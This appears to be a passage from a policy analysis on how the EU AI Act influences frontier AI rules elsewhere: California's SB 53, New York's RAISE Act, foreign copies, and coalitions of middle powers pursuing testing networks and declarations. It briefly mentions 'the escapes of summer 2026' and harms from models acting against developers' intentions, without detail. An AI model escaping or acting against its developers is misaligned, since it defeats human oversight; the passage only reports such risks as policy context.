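The change at xAI was more visible. The company released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report. On 20 August, 18 days after the European duties began, it published a risk management framework and a model card for Grok 4, which anyone in the world could read. But xAI had promised a framework in Seoul, published a draft in February 2025 and then missed its own deadline for finishing it. Researchers at rival companies had also criticised the Grok 4 release. The EU's deadline may have hurried xAI into doing something it had already promised.

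Public summaries of training data are harder to attribute to voluntary practice, because leading developers had been disclosing less and less about their data. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, found 39 summaries in early August and graded 38 of them in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Most got a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. MiniMax was the only Chinese provider with a summary.

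Another California law, AB 2013, could also be a cause, because it has required developers to describe their training data since January 2026. The European template also calls for the websites a company crawled most. AI Accountability Lab found that no provider had named specific sites, so the documents companies have published for the EU lack some of the detail that would make them more informative than California's.

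### Counting companies that cite the Act

*How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports a Thomson Reuters Foundation study of what 2,973 companies disclose about their AI use. Only 13% had a formal AI governance framework. Of those, 53% cited the AI Act, and 47% of the companies citing it were headquartered outside the EU.

Multiplying these percentages gives about 96 companies outside the EU, or 3% of the sample, including about 34 American ones. The study calls the effect "not yet broad-based" and finds it concentrated where companies have the strongest market reasons to comply, as Bradford's theory predicts.

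Hajdari writes that these foreign companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but also explains that it covers foreign companies whose systems are used in the EU. Many of the 96 probably have European customers and are simply obeying the law. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* treats this extraterritorial application and imitation by foreign legislatures as separate kinds of Brussels Effect. Neither kind shows that a company has changed how it treats customers outside the EU.

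The count also can't show whether companies are citing the Act more often, because it comes from a single round of data. The foundation's larger research programme on the subject also produced Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026). Asking the same companies again in 2027 would show whether citations are increasing. To show a change in conduct, researchers would have to check a practice such as human review of AI decisions. Only 12.4% of the companies had a policy requiring such review, and nearly half of those had not worked out how to do it.

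### California, New York and Illinois

US states matter most for frontier AI because they can bind the leading developers at home. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. The table compares these two laws with the EU's rules and with two foreign texts often called copies of the AI Act.

| Text | Computing threshold for frontier or systemic-risk models | Highest fine |
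|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million for the most serious breaches; 3% or €15 million for providers of general-purpose models |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ FLOP, set by decree | 30 million won, about €21,000 |
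| Brazil's Bill 2338 | None | 50 million reais per violation |

SB 53 resembles the Code in outline, but the details differ a good deal. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model when they release it, protect their models from theft and tell the state about critical safety incidents. California makes companies publish their frameworks in full, except for redactions for reasons such as trade secrets and security, while the Code has them send the full version to the AI Office. The Code generally calls for outside evaluators to test a model, whereas California only requires developers to disclose whether and how they used them. California also lacks the Commission's power to order a model's withdrawal.

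California goes further than the EU on internal deployment. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. The AI Act's coverage of such use is disputed, so California had no clear European rule to copy.

The history of SB 53 also points to American sources. Its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP had appeared in President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, before the EU agreed on 10²⁵. State senator Scott Wiener added the main transparency duties to his bill on 9 July 2025, a day before the Commission published the Code, and credited a group of experts convened by California's governor. He could have borrowed from drafts of the Code, which had been public for months, or found the same ideas in the developers' policies. Anthropic says the law formalises what responsible developers already did voluntarily.

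New York mostly borrowed from California. Its legislature passed a different version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, but the governor negotiated amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53 and described the result as building on California's framework. The two laws still differ on the deadline for reporting a safety incident, which is 72 hours in New York and usually 15 days in California. Both fall within the Code's range of two to fifteen days, but each state could have set its deadline without the Code.

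A duty in Illinois's SB 315 would not be evidence of European influence if it also appeared in the California law or in the companies' policies. A requirement to assess harmful manipulation would be much better evidence, particularly if the bill's sponsors had cited the Code.

### South Korea, Brazil and the search for copies

CEPA's survey of national AI laws found that only Canada and Brazil were drafting frameworks similar to the AI Act, and that two laws in Peru echo it. The survey compares countries one by one but sets no standard for how similar a text must be to count as a copy. It is also out of date, because Canada's bill lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025 and Vietnam adopted a law with risk tiers in December 2025. Privacy Laws & Business counts Chile as another case of imitation.

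South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, imposes special duties on "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, hiring and lending, much as the EU does for "high-risk" AI. But CEPA points out that South Korea does not require third-party audits or ban any practices, and combines the rules with tax breaks and research money for Korean companies. The act also requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. It uses the American threshold for these models rather than the European one.

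Brazil's bill is a closer copy of the AI Act. It sorts AI systems into excessive, high and lower risk, and the version that the Senate approved in December 2024 sets duties for general-purpose systems with "systemic risk", a term from the Act. Unlike the Act, it requires payment to copyright owners whose works train commercial models. Industry had weakened some of its high-risk provisions before the bill went to the lower house.

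Interest in the Act does not always lead to a law. Real Instituto Elcano says India looks to the Act for ideas on risk tiers and human oversight, yet the Indian government concluded in its November 2025 guidelines that the country did not need a separate AI law for now. Some South African civil-society groups worry about copying European digital rules uncritically. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank that opposes such copying, says the Act is increasingly a global reference point. It has a reason to stress the danger, so this is not independent evidence that the Act is spreading.

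Lawmakers outside Europe have so far borrowed mostly the Act's risk tiers for ordinary uses of AI. For frontier models, the texts outside Europe seem to have borrowed less from the Act than from a source they share with it, the safety policies that developers began publishing in 2023.

### Influence without copying

Governments that need to act quickly can also copy an existing law. CEPA suggests that a widely reported failure, such as a death caused by a self-driving vehicle, could lead politicians to use the AI Act as an "off-the-shelf" template. The escapes of summer 2026 partly tested this idea. The White House responded with a voluntary accord rather than European-style law. House Democrats requested incident reports within 48 hours, a deadline that matches the Code but not California's or New York's law. However, 48 hours is a common deadline, so the match may be a coincidence.

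The Code has also influenced documents that developers can use anywhere. In November 2025, METR (2025) released a public-domain sample safety framework that draws mainly on the Code's safety chapter and secondarily on SB 53 and common industry practice. A developer in Seoul that filled in the sample would adopt some European categories even if no European law applied to it. However, METR says the sample does not represent what it would recommend if there were no legal requirements.

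Companies might also accept the European rules as a minimum at home, because they have already paid to comply. In August 2025 OpenAI suggested to California's governor that the state treat developers who had signed the Code as complying with state requirements. This resembles the lobbying by exporters that Bradford described, except that OpenAI wanted the European rule in place of a state rule, not in addition to it. California did not agree. SB 53 lets officials accept equivalent federal rules for incident reports, but not the Code.

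Anthropic supported SB 53 and wants a similar federal law. The framework it has proposed to Congress would require a published safety framework, system cards and whistleblower protection. Anthropic says developers should address chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, and harms from models acting against their developers' intentions. It does not list manipulation, the clearest European addition to Anthropic's own compliance framework. Anthropic is therefore asking Congress for roughly what it already did voluntarily.

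### What would show that the EU was the cause

Timing can help show that the AI Act caused a change only if other possible causes came at different times. Between July and September 2025, the Code came out, the European duties began and California passed SB 53, so either European or Californian rules could explain almost any change that autumn. A developer's response to a duty that only the EU imposes, such as assessing manipulation, would avoid this problem. So would a change that a developer made for the European deadline and extended to other countries only later.

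Comparing the models a company sells in Europe with those it does not would be a better test of the AI Act's influence abroad than comparing companies that signed the Code with those that did not. Meta has to obey the Act despite refusing to sign, and Chinese developers differ from American ones in many other ways. If OpenAI reviewed the safety of both groups of models every six months, instead of only the European models, as the law requires, the European duty would have spread beyond the law's reach.

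Company records could settle, in some cases, whether the AI Act changed a developer's conduct. The AI Office could ask a developer for the memo in which it decided to add a test, and a court case might make similar documents public. For legislation, the equivalent evidence is drafting notes, committee testimony or a distinctive phrase. Phrases in company policies can also be traced to their source. For example, OpenAI's framework defines severe harm partly as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, figures that come from SB 53.

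The most convincing evidence would come from a change in the EU's rules. If the Commission removed manipulation from the Code and OpenAI and Anthropic then dropped it from their frameworks, the European rule would almost certainly have been the reason they kept it. If the Commission instead added an expensive test that no developer already ran and no American state required, and developers then ran it on every new model worldwide, that would show much more EU influence than anything in the record up to the end of 2026.

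## Coalitions of states without leading developers

States too small to influence a frontier developer alone might be able to do so together. The argument from capabilities holds only if nothing makes up for Europe's loss of leverage, and joint action by middle powers is the most ambitious attempt to make up for it. By early December 2026, governments had signed several declarations on frontier AI, but no coalition had any legal power over a developer.

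### What states could pool

Ten states that vote for a proposal in an international body have the same effect whether or not they agreed on it beforehand, but an agreement makes it more likely that all ten will vote for it.

Each new computing site adds to a coalition's capacity if it serves its own researchers and companies. In Report.az's *Costa* (2026), Commission President Ursula von der Leyen counts 19 "AI factories" open in the EU and seven larger "gigafactories" in preparation, for which she expects to raise about 30 billion euros. But training a frontier model takes a great many chips working together, so if a dozen countries each build a medium-sized site, they may get only mediocre models. Leicht's proposal that middle powers build frontier models jointly would avoid this but would be expensive, since 30 billion euros is less than a twentieth of Anthropic's computing commitments.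 Von der Leyen said that technological sovereignty would take at least 500 billion euros, including money for chips and models.

States can do more testing with the same expertise if they share it, because their institutes don't have to repeat each other's tests. A coalition can also keep most of its expertise when a member leaves, unless that member is the UK, whose institute has done much of the testing of restricted models.

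A state needs allies to use its position in the supply chain as leverage if others sell the same product. The Netherlands could withhold ASML's most advanced machines on its own. South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, but the American company Micron makes it too, so a South Korean embargo would partly benefit Micron. For products with several suppliers, the joint bargaining that *Europe 2031* recommends works only if every supplier takes part.

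Customers lose the most force when states act separately.

### Eight markets and one developer

According to the International Monetary Fund's October 2025 estimates, the EU, the UK, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia, India and Brazil together produced about $42 trillion of goods and services in 2025, while the US produced about $31 trillion.

Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year across the eight markets, with revenue from each proportional to its output. If the developer left some of them, customers waiting elsewhere would buy up to $4 billion worth of the freed computing capacity at the same price, and any capacity beyond that would sit idle. The last column shows, for each market, what the developer would lose by leaving only that one.

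| Market | Output in 2025 ($ trillion) | Assumed sales ($ billion) | Loss from leaving ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 21.1 | 10.1 | 6.1 |
| Japan | 4.3 | 2.1 | 0 |
| India | 4.1 | 2.0 | 0 |
| UK | 4.0 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Canada | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Brazil | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
| South Korea | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Australia | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| All eight together | 41.8 | 20.0 | 16.0 |

Seven of the eight rule-makers have no leverage alone, because the waiting customers would replace everything the developer gave up. The eighth, the EU, could cost the developer $6.1 billion. Together the eight could cost it $16 billion, because the waiting customers can't replace all eight markets at once.

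Now suppose the eight adopt a rule that would cost the developer $13 billion a year. The developer would comply, because withdrawing from all eight would cost it more. If Japan then made a side deal with Washington and dropped the rule, withdrawing from the other seven would cost the developer $13.9 billion, so it would still comply. If India followed, that figure would fall to $12 billion and the developer would withdraw. Japan and India could each believe that the coalition would survive its departure, and each would be right if the other stayed. If the EU alone left, the other seven could threaten a loss of only $5.9 billion.

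These figures depend heavily on the waiting list. If other customers would take $20 billion worth of capacity, even the whole coalition would have no leverage. Output is also only a rough guide to AI sales, since India produces nearly as much as Japan but has far more people with little money for subscriptions. InfoCom reported that von der Leyen said at the G7 summit in June 2026 that Europe and the US made up 70% of the world market, but she did not explain how she measured it. The EU and the US account for about 44% of world output. If her figure is right for AI, the other seven markets would add less than the table suggests.

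The example also assumes that every member can legally keep a developer out of its market, but most would have to pass a law first. The UK, Canada and India, for instance, have no law like the AI Act.

### The network of testing institutes

The oldest working arrangement among these states is a network of government AI institutes that first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members, which did not include India or Brazil, were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

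The network's original name was the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In 2025 the British government replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name, and the US government dropped "safety" from its own institute's name. That December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator.

In their first joint exercise, members tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on academic knowledge, multilingual ability and whether it invented facts when summarising a text. The second covered ten languages, including Korean, Kiswahili and Telugu, and found that models' safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English. In July 2025 a third exercise examined whether agents would leak sensitive information, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks. The members mainly wanted to learn why testers in different countries got different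 results for the same model, and how to make their methods consistent.

Cooperation helped here, because a single institute could hardly have covered so many languages well. But the first two exercises used models that anyone could download. The network has no power to obtain a restricted model, and its members did not get access to Mythos as a group in 2026.

### Declarations at the UN and in Paris

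On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway published a joint statement on frontier models. reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, describes how Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, recruited Canada's Mark Carney by text message in about ten minutes. Twenty-two leaders and ministers had signed by the launch. The text, in President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three requests:

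- companies should test models before deployment, as a mandatory step, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks;
- governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents;
- UN members should explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

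Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding and does not specify the thresholds. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed it, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). He also welcomed the first brief from the UN's new scientific panel on AI, published the same day.

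Of the eight markets in the example, only Canada, Australia and the EU, through von der Leyen, were on the list. Those three could cost the example's developer about $8 billion, half as much as all eight. Several of the EU's largest members, including France, Italy and Poland, had not signed individually, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*.

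France organised its own declaration, the official text of which is the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron brought together about fifty participants, in person and by video, including the US Treasury secretary and the leaders of Japan and the UK. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) lists the signatories' promises. Developers are to disclose known risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate their models and build in ways to shut them down. Governments are to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including across borders. Both are to develop a common evaluation framework, building on the institutes' network, and put non-sensitive results in a public repository.

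Six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies signed the declaration, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Japan and the UK attended without signing. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety organisation, thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that the French communiqué gives no timetable or penalties.

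The companies' signatures are still somewhat useful to small governments, which can now cite a promise when they ask for an evaluation. However, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to admit outside evaluators before they came to Paris.

### Canada's Technology Stability Board

Carney called for a global "technology stability" body in a Bloomberg interview in mid-September, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026). His model is the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. Its members are financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, and FSB (2026) describes the board's work as coordinating them and promoting effective policies.

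The Financial Stability Board agrees on recommendations but cannot fine banks, so it relies on national authorities to apply the recommendations to the banks they supervise. Its recommendations can reach the largest American banks because American authorities are members. A technology board without the US would have no member that supervises OpenAI or Anthropic in their home country.

Carney's comparison suggests that the new board would watch for risks and make recommendations. But Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said it would evaluate models before release to make sure they do what they are supposed to, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. That is a much larger task and would require access to unreleased models. Unless members required such a test before models could be sold, the board would depend on developers' goodwill, as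 the UK's institute does.

It is unclear which governments support the plan. Solomon discussed it with G7 ministers and convened G20 ministers to talk about AI safety. In November, three civil-society organisations asked the EU to back the board in the open letter Uuk summarised. Canada sounded hesitant at first. When reporters asked Solomon in September whether Canada was leading the international effort, he pointed to domestic legislation and Canada's investment in Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

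By 3 December, Solomon, Canada's AI minister, was saying the country urgently needed the global safety board. A few days earlier, the government had disclosed an AI-enabled attack on its systems that affected at least 4,600 people and organisations. When asked whether the board would definitely be created, Solomon replied that Canada was working with its allies (Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026)).

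### The EU's push for a global agreement

The EU has been asking for international rules since well before the American midterm elections. At the G7 summit in June, von der Leyen proposed that members share information and that independent bodies evaluate models before they go on sale. She compared these evaluations to testing aircraft before they fly. In late September the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the EU would keep seeking an agreement despite American opposition, according to the Armenian site mitk.am.

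After the Democrats won Congress in November, EU officials hoped a weaker Trump would make agreement more likely, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk cites. Von der Leyen said working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global governance, though it would take time. Virkkunen said the EU was pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the UN. In these statements, neither official described the powers that a new agreement would create.

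European governments differ on which international body should oversee AI. Calea Europeană's *UE pledează pentru adoptarea unor norme globale privind inteligența artificială* reports that Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, wants one like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, also prefers that model, inside the UN, but is open to others because some governments might reject a body simply for belonging to the UN. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, would rather use the G7 and G20, which he finds more focused. An agency with inspectors would need American consent to enter American data centres, and it could not do its main job without that access. An agreement to exchange incident reports could start with the reports its members already receive.

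The US has rejected the larger plans. Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the US would oppose any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, argued that rapid progress was no reason to restrain AI with new global institutions. Andrew Puzder, the American ambassador to the EU, offered cooperation but said the US would not accept regulation that stopped its companies from staying ahead of China.

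The midterms do not remove this obstacle. The president negotiates treaties, and the Senate must approve them by a two-thirds vote. Democrats would therefore need as many Republican senators as they would to override a veto. Congress could pass compatible domestic rules more easily, although Trump could veto them.

The G20 may offer an earlier opportunity. The UK takes over its presidency from the US in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants AI at the centre of its discussions, according to Libnanews. But the G20 works by consensus, so American officials could still weaken or block a joint text.

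China has been more willing to talk but has committed to little. Carney met President Xi Jinping on 17 November, and the Canadian account records an agreement to strengthen cooperation but mentions no mechanism or timetable (EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026)). The next day Carney called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk" (Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026)).

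### Side deals and dependence

In September and October 2025 the US signed "technology prosperity deals" with the UK, Japan and South Korea. These non-binding memoranda cover AI, quantum computing and other technologies, and favour what the governments call "pro-innovation" AI policy. None of the three partners was on the Finnish and Norwegian list a year later. That could be a coincidence, since India and Brazil had no such deal and didn't sign either. The United Arab Emirates did sign the list, even though it had agreed in 2025 to build a huge AI campus with American companies and relies on American chips for it.

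A partner that joins a coalition risks losing the benefits of its memorandum, even though the memoranda do not forbid joining. In December 2025 American officials suspended work on the British deal because of disagreements over trade, including the UK's digital services tax. A British minister considering a joint rule on frontier models would have to expect similar treatment. The UK also regained early access to American models in October 2026 by lobbying the White House on its own, which may have been easier than bargaining on behalf of eight governments.

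Dependence gives states a reason to join a coalition but also makes joining risky. In June 2026, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warned that Canada relied too heavily on foreign suppliers and that others could use AI against Canadians (AP, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns foreign AI platforms can be used*, 2026). Days later, after the US export order against Anthropic, he compared the danger of relying on so few models to the financial system's weaknesses before 2008 (Stan, *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*, 2026). But a country whose ministries and banks run on American cloud services would suffer quickly if the United States retaliated against it for joining a coalition. Many of these countries also rely on American troops or intelligence.

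Members also compete with one another. Most want the same data centres, engineers and investors, and a government can attract them by promising lighter rules. Members share costs more easily when they do not have to compete for a single site. Canada and Germany, for example, agreed in September to invest up to $300 million in LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design.

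Coalition members also differ in their laws and domestic AI companies. At the Paris meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more cooperation on testing but said states could supervise models in different ways. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to letting a few Silicon Valley companies set the standard and "pull up the ladder behind them". A government with a company like Cohere or Mistral to protect may want looser rules than one with no AI company.

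Better models could give states more reason to leave a coalition, but also more reason to form one. The more useful American models become, the more Washington can offer a state that drops a joint rule. More capable models can also cause worse incidents, which give states a reason to act together. Canada shows how quickly that can change a government's policy. When Solomon took office in 2025, he said Canada would not go it alone on AI governance if the US and China were not interested, according to paNOW. Sixteen months later, his prime minister was proposing a global board over American objections. No government has yet had to give up anything valuable to belong to one of these coalitions, so their members' commitment is mostly untested.

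### Treaties without the leading power

Smaller states have made important treaties without the US. In 1996 Canada invited other governments to return to Ottawa the following year and sign a ban on anti-personnel landmines. In December 1997, 122 states did. The US, Russia, China and India stayed out, but members destroyed tens of millions of mines and the open trade in them nearly ended. In 2014 the US government promised to follow the treaty's main terms everywhere except the Korean peninsula. It reversed that policy in 2020, restored it in 2022 and sent mines to Ukraine in 2024.

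The mine ban succeeded largely because its members were giving up their own weapons and needed nobody's permission. Some still reconsidered when they felt threatened. Finland left the treaty in January 2026 because of the danger from Russia, eight months before its president helped launch the call for control of frontier AI.

The EU secured enough ratifications for the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases to take effect after the US rejected it in 2001. The treaty had to be ratified by countries responsible for at least 55% of industrialised countries' 1990 emissions. The US had produced about 36%, so the others could not reach 55% without Russia. In May 2004 the EU agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and Russia ratified the protocol that November. A coalition can therefore make side deals of its own. But the treaty did not limit American emissions, just as an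 AI treaty without the US would not bind American developers at home.

The International Criminal Court is the clearest warning that a powerful state can get around a coalition's rules by dealing with other states one at a time. After the court began work in 2002, the US asked other governments to promise not to hand over Americans, and it cut military aid to some that refused. About 100 governments signed such agreements. The court survived, but the US got much of the protection it wanted.

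The mine ban is the best guide to what a coalition could do about AI without US agreement, because governments can make rules for their own conduct. Members could share every serious incident report they receive and agree that their ministries will buy only models that a member's institute has tested. A developer that refused testing would lose those contracts. But the tests would cover only the models that developers chose to offer those governments.
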